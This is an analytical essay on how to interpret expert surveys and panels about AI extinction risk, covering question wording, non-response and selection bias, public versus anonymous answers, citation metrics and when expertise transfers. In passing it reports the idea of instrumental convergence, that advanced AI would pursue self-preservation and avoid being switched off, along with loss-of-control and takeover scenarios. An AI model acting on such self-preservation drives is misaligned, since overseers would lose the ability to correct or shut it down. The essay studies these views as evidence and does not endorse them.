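When Scott Fahlman said on Metafact that he worried more about pathogens and nuclear weapons than about AI, he may have been assuming that AI would progress slowly. If progress is slow, the institute's median expert attributes roughly 30 percent of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. If it is rapid, the share is about two thirds. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming entangled with every other route to catastrophe, much as the forum commenter had said in reply to Fahlman. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own.

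Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Besides speed, they disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A listener could ask an expert which events would count as warnings and what governments would do about them.

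Forecasts of the pace of progress also depend on wording. Respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2042, but gave the automation of all occupations the same chance only by 2098. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines should be able to do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported a larger gap in 2023, between 2047 and 2116. In 2022 the dates were about a century apart.

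The surveyors don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in the definitions and questions may account for some of it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to sit unused for generations. The word "occupation" may make people think of a nurse or a judge, with the customs and laws around the job, while "task" may make them think of something a computer does. An expert who expects no dangerous AI "for a very long time" might therefore mean the 2040s or the end of the century, depending on whether he pictured tasks or occupations.

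AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also varies how it asks for dates. It asks some respondents for the year in which an event reaches a given probability, and others for the event's probability by a given year. A person with settled views would give matching answers either way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts found early on that its respondents were sensitive to framing, and it has kept all the versions so that readers can see how far the answers differ.

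### Are the questions fair?

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI researchers Thomas Dietterich and Tim van Erven criticised the 2023 questions. They objected that the questions presuppose HLMI or don't specify how AI would cause extinction.

The objection about HLMI is correct for the five-way question, which asks respondents to assume that HLMI exists. A researcher might think HLMI has only a 10 percent chance of ever existing, and a 50 percent chance of an extremely bad result if it does. She would have to answer 50 percent, although she puts the overall danger at 5 percent. Reading her answer as a forecast would overstate her concern tenfold. But the main question doesn't ask anyone to assume HLMI, and respondents in 2023 gave slightly higher answers to it, so this assumption can't explain the headline result.

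A better objection to the main question is that it doesn't specify a mechanism. One researcher might answer 5 percent while thinking of an engineered virus, and another while thinking of machines that slowly take over the economy. Their identical answers would hide a disagreement about what the danger is. But the median was higher for the version that named loss of control as the cause, so this objection doesn't show that the survey exaggerates the risk.

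In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies to the broader criticism that even experts have no sound technical basis for predicting AI's future. She agrees that the forecasts are probably unreliable and wants people to treat them as rough estimates. But she thinks they are still worth collecting, because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That would be strongly reassuring if true, and a survey can show that it is false even if every number in it is a guess. She adds that governments have to act on guesses anyway when they decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it.

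Her first reason is convincing, but it supports only a modest conclusion. The surveys refute the claim that researchers are confident that AI is safe. They don't establish that the risk is 10 percent rather than 2 percent, especially when a few extra words in the question can double the median answer.

The FAQ also raises the worry that people who rarely use probabilities say "5 percent" when they mean something like one in a million. Some respondents probably do this. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 0.08 percent for 2030 shows that a panel with more practice will use much smaller numbers when it thinks they fit. But about a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave at least a one-in-four chance, which would be a strange answer from someone who considers the danger almost impossible.

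### What the panellists said no to

The words on Metafact's scale are vaguer than any of these survey questions. In 2016 AI Impacts asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly make themselves more intelligent, was broadly correct. It defined "unlikely" as 21 to 40 percent and "quite unlikely" as 20 percent or less. If the six Metafact panellists who chose "unlikely" had meant the same range, each of them would have put the danger well above the median in any AI Impacts survey. They probably meant something lower, but it's impossible to be sure from the word alone.

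Their reasons are more informative than their ratings, because most of the reasons are tied to a particular period. Aaron Snoswell, on The Conversation's panel, answered "no" mainly because of the weaknesses of current models. Several others looked further ahead. Fahlman's first reason covered the next couple of decades, and Alan Bundy, Matthew O'Brien, George Montañez and Simon Coghlan all thought that much more advanced AI was not close.

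Only a few of the reasons would apply at any date, such as Sarah Vivienne Bentley's point that humans make and regulate AI and Fahlman's point about evolved drives. Yingxu Wang's point about protected operating layers would too, if he meant that no future machine could get around them.

All of these answers are useful to a listener who wants to know about the next five years. For the century, a "no" based on today's systems has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an expert could say it whether or not later systems will be dangerous. Answers about the coming decades are stronger evidence, but only for the period they cover. If Fahlman wrote his around 2018, his couple of decades end around 2038, only four years before the date by which the 2024 survey puts the chance of HLMI at 50%.

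Roman Yampolskiy's confident "yes" on Metafact has a similar problem. His argument about control would apply equally to a superintelligent system built in 2030 or in 2200, so his "near certain" could be sincere even if he thought a catastrophe before 2050 improbable. Someone deciding what to do about AI in the next ten years would need to know when he expects such a system to exist.

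## Who answers such questions, and who stays silent?

Even a well-worded question collects only the views of the people who answer it. To be heard, an expert has to enter the field, receive the question, decide to reply and stay to the end. On a public panel, the expert must also answer under their own name. If people with one view get through any of these steps more often than people with another, the result will be skewed, and a larger sample won't correct it.

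Who chooses to answer can determine whether the Metafact panel's answers raise or lower a listener's estimate of the risk. Suppose she starts with a 50 percent probability that the risk is substantial, and assumes that experts say no 80 percent of the time if it is negligible and 50 percent of the time if it is substantial. If she treats the panel's nine noes and two yeses as independent, her probability falls to 8 percent. Now suppose that experts inclined to say no were also three times as likely to answer. Noes would then make up 92 percent of the answers if the risk were negligible and 75 percent if it were substantial, or about ten and eight of the eleven answers. Nine noes fit a substantial risk slightly better, so the same panel would raise her probability from 50 to 62 percent.

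If instead the worried experts were three times as likely to answer, nine noes would be surprising, and her probability would fall below 1 percent. If the experts weren't independent, both figures would be closer to 50 percent. But she can't tell from the 82 percent whether to raise or lower her probability, because she doesn't know who chose to answer.

### Who enters the field

People choose a career in AI partly because of what they believe about it. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), an online forum summary of Grace's 2023 results, commented that being an AI researcher "selects for thinking AI is promising". Someone who expects the technology to fizzle out has little reason to spend decades on it. The field therefore probably overrepresents people who expect AI to become powerful, which could raise both hopes and fears among researchers.

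People who think building powerful AI is reckless have a reason to avoid or leave the field, which would make the remaining researchers look calmer. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing to build systems they can't control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). AI Impacts invites people who published at leading venues in the previous year to its survey, so a researcher who quits the field will soon stop being invited.

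Other people enter the field because they are worried. Evan Hubinger's job at Anthropic, for example, is to make sure that AI systems act in line with human values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions two further, opposing effects. Researchers may see technical difficulties that outsiders miss, which would raise their risk estimates, or people who choose this career may be too sure that the difficulties can be solved, which would lower them. Nobody knows the net effect. It can't explain all the disagreement, though, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes.

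### Who receives the question

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's publications at six venues and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. Because this population has a clear definition, outsiders can at least ask who is missing from it.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the list of surveyed venues left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Many people at those conferences concentrate on present harms, so including them might lower the estimates, but that is a guess. The 2022 survey covered only two venues, and adding four more hardly changed the answers. This is mildly reassuring, although none of the six specialises in ethics.

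A list of authors also leaves out people who build AI systems without publishing. According to the Los Angeles Times, Coxon claimed that those who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. If this is true of his former colleagues, leaving out those who don't publish makes the survey's figures too low. But he is one person reporting what others think.

Opt-in groups, whose members volunteered, are not drawn from any such list. Metafact's panel leaned towards no, possibly because a fact-checking website attracts experts who want to correct what they see as a popular myth. Two groups polled in 2026 leaned strongly towards yes.

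| Group | Respondents | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Harvard event audience, March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares and the moderator, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, polled the audience before and after the talk. The figures in the table are from the first poll, so the talk can't have influenced them.

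*Views on AI Existential Risk* gives several reasons why this audience's estimates were so much higher than the researchers'. The respondents were self-selected and came from a different population. About half worked outside academia, and only eight were faculty or academic researchers. The question was also different, because it added the word "unimpeded" and used ranges of probability. More than two years had passed since the researchers answered, and AI had improved a great deal.

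The ranges can explain only part of the 34-point gap between the means. The widest ranges were 20 points across, and the organisers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so no estimate shifted by more than 10 points. The passage of time probably explains little of the gap either, because the mean among AI researchers rose by only about two points between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. The effect of the word "unimpeded" is harder to judge. A respondent who expects governments to step in before a disaster could give a much higher answer when told to assume that they won't.

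Another question in the same poll avoids the problem of wording because two earlier polls had used exactly the same words. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed, compared with 70 percent of American voters in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The dates and populations still differ, but a gap of more than 50 points between two groups connected with one university suggests that the choice to attend mattered a great deal. Attendees who knew little about the subject gave estimates similar to those of self-described experts.

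The Summit on Existential Security brought together people who lead or shape work on existential risk. Its organisers warned that such a group probably overrepresents people who had already decided the risks deserve their attention. They also published only the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to share them, which is another filter. No one in this group gave an estimate below 5 percent, the median among AI researchers.

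The summit's question also differed by covering human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, so its 25 percent may include risks such as nuclear war or a pandemic as well as AI. Both 2026 polls are useful evidence of what people at these events believed, but they don't show what AI researchers in general believe, and neither does Metafact's 82 percent.

### Who replies

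In 2023 Grace and colleagues emailed a survey to 18,459 working addresses. About 82 percent of recipients never opened it, 492 opened it but answered nothing, and 2,778 answered at least one question, for a response rate of 15 percent. The rate was 17 percent in 2022. In the University College London survey, about 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry, but AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at only 4 percent.

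Low response rates bias a survey only if the people who stay silent think differently from those who reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If sceptics often refuse for this reason, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

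Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. That would bias the results only if busy people have different views about the risk. She suspected that the replies came disproportionately from people who get less email or are keen to be heard, and hence from junior researchers. Tim van Erven, who also criticised the questions, answered the survey but later regretted it, so the results include at least one of the survey's critics.

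Few people can have opened the survey and then refused to answer, as Dietterich did. Suppose 40 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and all 492 people who left without answering would have put it lower. Adding them to the sample would lower the share from 40 percent to 34. Some people may also have refused without opening the survey, since the invitation linked to earlier rounds. But most people who didn't answer never saw the questions, and nobody knows why most of them ignored the email.

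### How far off the surveys could be

A survey with a low response rate reveals very little unless we assume something about the people who didn't reply. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. Suppose only 10 percent of the researchers invited had replied, roughly the rate that Grace and colleagues say one would expect for a survey with over 20,000 invitations. The true share of invited researchers with that view would then be about 5 percent if none of those who didn't reply held it, and about 95 percent if all of them did.

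The same calculation applies to surveys with more reassuring results. The London survey had a 4 percent response rate, so the share of all invited researchers who would have named existential risk as their biggest worry could be anywhere from 0.1 to 96 percent.

A commenter called lilly, responding to Grace, argued that the response rate was too low to say much about what AI researchers think. She pointed out that the standard at leading medical journals is a rate above 60 or 65 percent. A high rate narrows the range of possible results, but if 60 percent respond and 51 percent of them are worried, the true share could still be anywhere from 31 to 71 percent. A high rate also doesn't correct for the earlier filters. About 72 percent of the people at the Harvard event answered the first poll, which would meet that standard, but they had all chosen to attend a talk about extinction.

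A more useful approach is to ask how strongly researchers' opinions would have to affect whether they reply to shift the result by a given amount. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did this in his answer to lilly. He took 40 percent as the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and supposed that concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as unconcerned ones. He said the true share would then be about 20 percent.

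The exact figure is 18 percent. Among those who replied, the odds of being concerned were 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Because the concerned were three times as likely to reply, the odds among everyone surveyed are a third of that, or 2 to 9, which means 2 in 11 people, or 18 percent, were concerned. The table shows the results for other ratios and for the 51 percent reported in 2024.

| Who was more likely to reply | True share if the survey found 40% | True share if the survey found 51% |
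|---|---|---|
| Concerned, 3 times | 18% | 26% |
| Concerned, 2 times | 25% | 34% |
| Concerned, 1.5 times | 31% | 41% |
| Neither | 40% | 51% |
| Unconcerned, 1.5 times | 50% | 61% |

Christiano thought a ratio of 3, or even 2, implausibly large. The invitation described the topic as progress in AI, so a researcher's view of extinction would have only indirectly affected whether they opened it. The largest demographic differences he could find, such as between academia and industry or between junior and senior authors, were about 1.5 to 1. He expected any effect of opinion to be similar, which would put the true share between 30 and 50 percent.

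His comparison isn't conclusive, because people's opinions about AI's future may affect their interest in a survey on that subject more than their seniority does. But the larger ratios require high response rates from concerned researchers. With an overall response rate of 15 percent, a ratio of 3 means that a third of concerned researchers replied and only a ninth of the others. For the true share of concerned researchers to be 10 percent, they would have had to reply at a rate of 60 percent, which is hard to believe of busy people receiving a vague email from a stranger.

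lilly's suspicion came partly from conversations with two computer science professors. One of them, who was sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, thought that the survey didn't match what friends and colleagues said. Grace asked why that impression should be less biased than the survey. An academic's friends and colleagues are also a selected group, and nobody can work out a response rate for them.

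Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences. About 20 percent took part (524 of 2,652). The median respondent gave a 2 percent probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, compared with 5 percent in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. This could mean that worried people are overrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys, but one survey with a slightly higher response rate is weak evidence for that, especially since a few answers can move a median from one low round number to another.

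### How AI Impacts defends its sample

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace argues that large bias is unlikely. Her team wrote to each researcher individually and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". People could look at three pages of questions before answering any, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Some recipients may have recognised Grace or her organisation, but when she varied the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations, the response rate stayed about the same.

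In 2023 her team also offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, then extended the offer to everyone after the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate. Payment helps because it attracts people without strong feelings about the subject. Christiano noted that it may also make academics and junior employees more likely to reply.

lilly suggested offering $100 to a smaller random sample. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe. In the FAQ, Grace still lists much larger payments to some respondents as a way to estimate the remaining bias. This would be a better test than further argument, because it would reveal the opinions of people who normally stay silent.

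Grace accepts that some people refuse because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested they might be about 10 percent of non-respondents. She thinks this is probably too high and says the effect would be small even if it were right. A calculation supports her. Out of 100 invited researchers, 15 reply and 85 don't, so at 10 percent, 8.5 would be refusing because of their opinions. If all of these put the risk near zero and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share giving at least a 10 percent chance would fall only from 40 to about 37 percent, and the median would remain at 5 percent.

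People who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, as Grace also accepts. They are likely to be particularly interested in the effects of machines smarter than humans, but only 10.3 percent of respondents reported that much interest. Even if all of these respondents gave high estimates, removing them would lower a 40 percent share of high estimates only to 33 percent.

The known demographic differences are also limited. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84 percent of the average rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate makes the survey's figures slightly too low.

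Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject. They said they couldn't remember thinking about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, or that the topic had come up in conversation only a few times. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. Such people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to spread alarm about AI.

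This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the median of 5 percent. It is much weaker evidence that the survey has the right proportions of worried and dismissive researchers, because the answers of respondents who had barely thought about the subject can't show whether people who had studied the arguments and rejected them skipped the survey.

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 500 have barely thought about the risk and put it at 5 percent, 250 have thought about it and put it at 20 percent, and 250 have thought about it and put it at zero. If everyone except the last group replies to a survey, the median is 5 percent both for all respondents and for those who have barely thought about the risk, so Grace's check finds no problem. But a third of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, compared with a quarter of the field. The survey's median would be wrong only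 if the researchers who put the risk at zero and didn't reply made up more than half the field.

The check also assumes that people who have barely thought about the subject reply for reasons unrelated to their views. This is plausible, but some of them may have avoided the subject because they find it silly, and may avoid surveys about AI's future for the same reason.

The better this defence works, the weaker the median is as evidence of considered expert judgement. If people who have hardly thought about extinction give the same median as everyone else, 5 percent may partly be what a technically educated person writes down to mean "a small chance, but I don't know". Christiano considered this a much larger complication than non-response. In his view, the typical researcher hasn't thought seriously about AI's effects but finds a range of bad outcomes plausible. The survey may therefore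 represent the field fairly well but contain little analysis of the risk.

### Who finishes

Respondents who dislike questions about extinction could also stop halfway, but 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and on average 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that the median would still be 5 percent if the missing people were always the least worried ones.

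Many more people dropped out of the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues report that 536 of the 738 respondents (73 percent) finished. If all 202 who left early were unconcerned, their absence could have raised the median considerably. But the main question had the same median of 5 percent in 2023, when almost nobody dropped out, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the 2022 result.

The London survey's organisers appear to have excluded 20 percent of the completed questionnaires, according to AI Impacts. Whether this changed the results depends on why they did so. AI Impacts also has an interest in the comparison, since it was defending its own methods.

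### Who speaks under their own name

AI Impacts promises its respondents anonymity, whereas Metafact and The Conversation published their panellists' names. A named expert has to consider what colleagues, employers and the public will think of the answer. In 2018 an academic who called AI an existential threat might have worried about looking foolish, which would have made a public panel more likely to answer no. An academic who dismisses the threat in 2026, when extinction warnings make headlines, might instead worry about looking complacent.

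Coxon describes this pressure inside AI companies. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that executives choose their words "in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate their concern. Outsiders can't check private conversations, though, and Coxon may remember the frightened ones best. Some people at these companies also speak openly. The Los Angeles Times reported that Hubinger, while still working at Anthropic, wrote publicly the same week that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent.

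Researchers could measure the effect by telling a random half of a survey's respondents that their names would be published. Any difference between the two halves' answers would show how far public statements depart from private ones.

Journalists then choose which of the named experts to quote. A journalist who writes an article about five leading experts who warn of extinction has looked for people who gave that warning, and could have found five whether or not the danger was real. The number of experts in the article therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, as does the number in an article about experts who dismiss the threat. A reader can still learn from the reasons the experts give in either article.

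## Does expertise in AI carry over to judging extinction risk?

A listener who can't judge the arguments might trust the more eminent experts. MacDonald tried this with the Metafact panel, ranking its members by citations (how often other publications refer to their work) and by h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each and the rest have no more than 20. The physicist Hirsch proposed the measure in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005) to help universities and funders compare scientists.

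| Researcher | Answer on Metafact | h-index | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | did not answer | 140 | 293,633 |
| Wang | extremely unlikely | 67 | 15,361 |
| Bundy | unlikely | 45 | 10,049 |
| Yampolskiy | near certain | 44 | 6,279 |
| Chella | unlikely | 32 | 3,840 |
| Fahlman | extremely unlikely | 29 | 12,341 |
| O'Brien | unlikely | 23 | 2,598 |
| Nye | likely | 17 | 1,336 |
| Yudkowsky | did not answer | 13 | 1,021 |
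| Montañez | unlikely | 11 | 402 |
| Pal | unlikely | 10 | 755 |
| Hadoux | unlikely | 9 | 246 |

MacDonald added two people who were not on the panel. He was sure Eliezer Yudkowsky would have chosen "near certain". He inferred Yann LeCun's view from LeCun's remarks about people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans want. He pointed out that LeCun has over 280 times as many citations as Yudkowsky.

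Among the people who answered, the eight who said no have an average h-index of 28, and the two who said yes have an average of 31. Adding LeCun to the first group and Yudkowsky to the second reverses the order, with averages of 41 and 25. Roman Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic panellist, has a higher h-index than six of the eight who said no.

If MacDonald can cite LeCun, someone else can cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Anyone who gives LeCun's opinion great weight because of his standing in the field has to give theirs similar weight, so we can't settle whether the risk is negligible by appealing to eminence. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent doesn't help Yudkowsky much either, since it is far from certainty.

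The h-index is also a crude measure of eminence. MacDonald quoted Hirsch's benchmarks for scientists after 20 years of work. An index of 20 indicates a successful scientist and 40 an outstanding one. MacDonald didn't give the panellists' career lengths, which matter because an h-index can never fall. An index of 45 would be outstanding after 20 years but only successful after 45 years. Hirsch warned that a single number gives only a rough picture of a scientist and that typical values differ between fields. The highest index he found among physicists was 110, while ten leading life scientists all had 120 or more. He also said that people in unfashionable areas don't reach the highest values, and AI safety was a small specialism when the panel answered. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021) is more critical of the measure than Hirsch was.

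Even a perfect measure of achievement in AI would be useful here only if achievement in AI made people better at judging extinction risk.

### How a layperson can recognise an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how someone who knows little about a subject can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He distinguished people with a reputation for expertise from real experts, who hold many true beliefs about the subject and can use them to answer new questions. In one of his examples, a man with his eyes closed hears someone describe the make and colour of each passing car. He has reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

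Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of each expert's competence, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Citation counts are closest to the third kind, since they reflect what other researchers found worth using. Goldman thought credentials ultimately rest on agreement within a field, because established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts those authorities consider fundamental. If a whole field shares a mistake, its credentials won't reveal it. He cited Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, whose expertise Dawes found very doubtful despite its many credentials.

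Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a layperson can sometimes check them without becoming an expert. In 2000, only someone with training could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who repeatedly gets such questions right in advance must know something that other people don't. Similarly, when a mechanic says which repair will fix an engine, the owner can check by seeing whether the engine starts after the repair.

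People who build AI systems can often check their predictions about them. If a researcher says that a new training method will make a model better at mathematics, other people can train the model and test it. A prediction that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 can be proved wrong if people are still alive in 2101, but nobody would be left to confirm it. People might survive a permanent loss of control over AI, but they would find out too late to act on the warning. Experts also make shorter-term predictions about AI, and their record on those is better evidence of their judgment about extinction risk than their h-index is.

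Goldman allowed a layperson to extend trust from a few tested experts to the people they train or recommend. This is possible in AI engineering, where some people have built systems that work, but nobody has passed a comparable test for judging extinction risk. An endorsement from Bengio or LeCun is therefore much stronger evidence that a colleague can design neural networks than that the colleague's estimate of the risk is accurate.

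### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Psychologists have reached a similar result by studying when experience produces good judgement. Daniel Kahneman mostly studied errors in intuition, while Gary Klein studied its successes. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt certain. Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often saw at once what to do. Other researchers in his tradition found that nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive.

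In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein compared their views and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

Building AI systems meets both conditions fairly well. An engineer who changes how a small model learns can often see within hours or days whether it makes fewer errors, and she may do this hundreds of times. Her hunch that a training run is about to fail deserves trust for the same reason the nurse's hunch about a sick baby does.

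Kahneman and Klein argued that expert intuition is reliable only when the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had feedback to learn from. Forecasting extinction meets neither condition. They treated long-range political events as effectively unpredictable, and asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The danger from AI over the coming century depends partly on political events such as wars and rivalries between governments. Nobody has had feedback on forecasts of extinction either, including both the safety researchers who expect disaster and the engineers who don't.

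Experts often fail to notice when they have moved from a question they can judge to one they can't. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but have no idea whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a researcher who is usually right about whether an AI model will learn faster may feel equally qualified to judge whether AI will destroy humanity, because both questions are about AI.

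An expert's confidence doesn't solve this problem. According to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends on how well the person's information fits together, even if the information is poor. A simple, coherent story about evolved drives or uncontrollable machines can therefore make someone very certain on little evidence.

Mizrahi takes a harsher view in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases. This is too sweeping for experts in general. A review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, found real expertise in astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. However, forecasting human extinction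 is much more like a stockbroker's task than a livestock judge's.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but an expert may have an explicit argument instead. An astronomer can predict the eclipse of 2130 because she calculates it from laws that other people have tested many times. Nobody has comparable laws for superintelligent machines. An argument about how such machines would behave could still be sound despite the lack of feedback, but it has to persuade on its merits, because the speaker's professional success is little evidence that the conclusion is true.

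### Which parts of the question AI researchers can judge

Expertise in AI carries over to some of the premises in arguments about extinction risk. Alan Bundy and colleagues from Edinburgh told British defence scientists working on the Strategic Defense Initiative that they were worried about false alarms, and the scientists admitted that they agreed. The question was about war, but the crucial premise was whether complex software would work reliably the first time, and computer scientists had plenty of experience with that.

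A listener can therefore give the Metafact panel's technical claims more weight than its conclusions. Scott Fahlman had the expertise to say that the AI of his day recognised patterns but couldn't plan. His expectation that this would remain true for decades was less well supported, and his claim that terrorists with AI could do only localised damage depended on matters outside computer science.

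MacDonald's own reason for doubting the threat has little to do with computer science. He thinks a hostile AI would fail because it would have to obtain materials through supply chains that run through poor countries, in a world where many people don't use the internet. This may be a good objection, but the roughly 45,000 citations on the panel's "no" side don't support it. A logistics manager would judge it better than most of the people he ranked. Similarly, a computer scientist who expects AI to kill everyone with an engineered virus needs a biologist to confirm that such a virus is possible.

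### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Some researchers specialise in the risk itself. Yampolskiy, who is one of them, argues that most AI researchers are experts in a single branch, such as computer vision, and that this doesn't make them experts in AI safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether AI experts know the safety literature. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

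Field emailed 1,090 people. About 10 percent replied, and he reported results for 111. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students and 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and found most of the safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also funded his work. He counted anyone with a year of professional experience or graduate-level coursework as an expert. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

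One of the terms he asked about was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. The usual reply to Fahlman's point about survival instincts relies on this idea, which is also central to the fear of losing control of AI.

In Field's detailed results, 21 percent of experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The remaining 16 percent knew a little about it, so at least 37 percent had heard of it, rather than the 21 percent given in the abstract. The alignment problem was much better known, and 47 percent knew it well or fairly well.

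Not knowing a term is only weak evidence that someone doesn't know the idea. In the same survey, 43 percent had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for choosing a model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. People who train models do this routinely, whatever they call it. Likewise, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, far more than the 21 percent who knew instrumental convergence well.

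The respondents were also less dismissive than their unfamiliarity might suggest. Seventy-eight percent (77 in the body of the paper) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to worry about it. Agreeing with either statement also doesn't show how likely a respondent thinks extinction is.

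### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubt?

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

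The relationship is weaker than this contrast suggests. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Some of the correlation probably comes from safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and strongly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off. They made up 9 percent of the sample, while 23 percent of the sample knew scalable oversight well. If all the safety researchers were in that 23 percent and none of them agreed that people can always turn AI off, then about 25 percent of the others in the group must have agreed. Leaving the safety researchers out would then shrink the gap from 26 points to 16.

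The remaining gap could exist because people who find a worry implausible don't usually read about it, so it doesn't show that ignorance causes doubt. Suppose that 30 out of 100 researchers find the danger plausible when they first hear of it and 70 don't. Half of the first group and a tenth of the second go on to read the safety literature, and it changes nobody's mind. The readers are then 15 worried researchers and 7 unworried ones, so 68 percent of them are worried, compared with 19 percent of the 78 who didn't read it. A survey of these researchers would show a strong link between knowledge and concern that reading did not cause.

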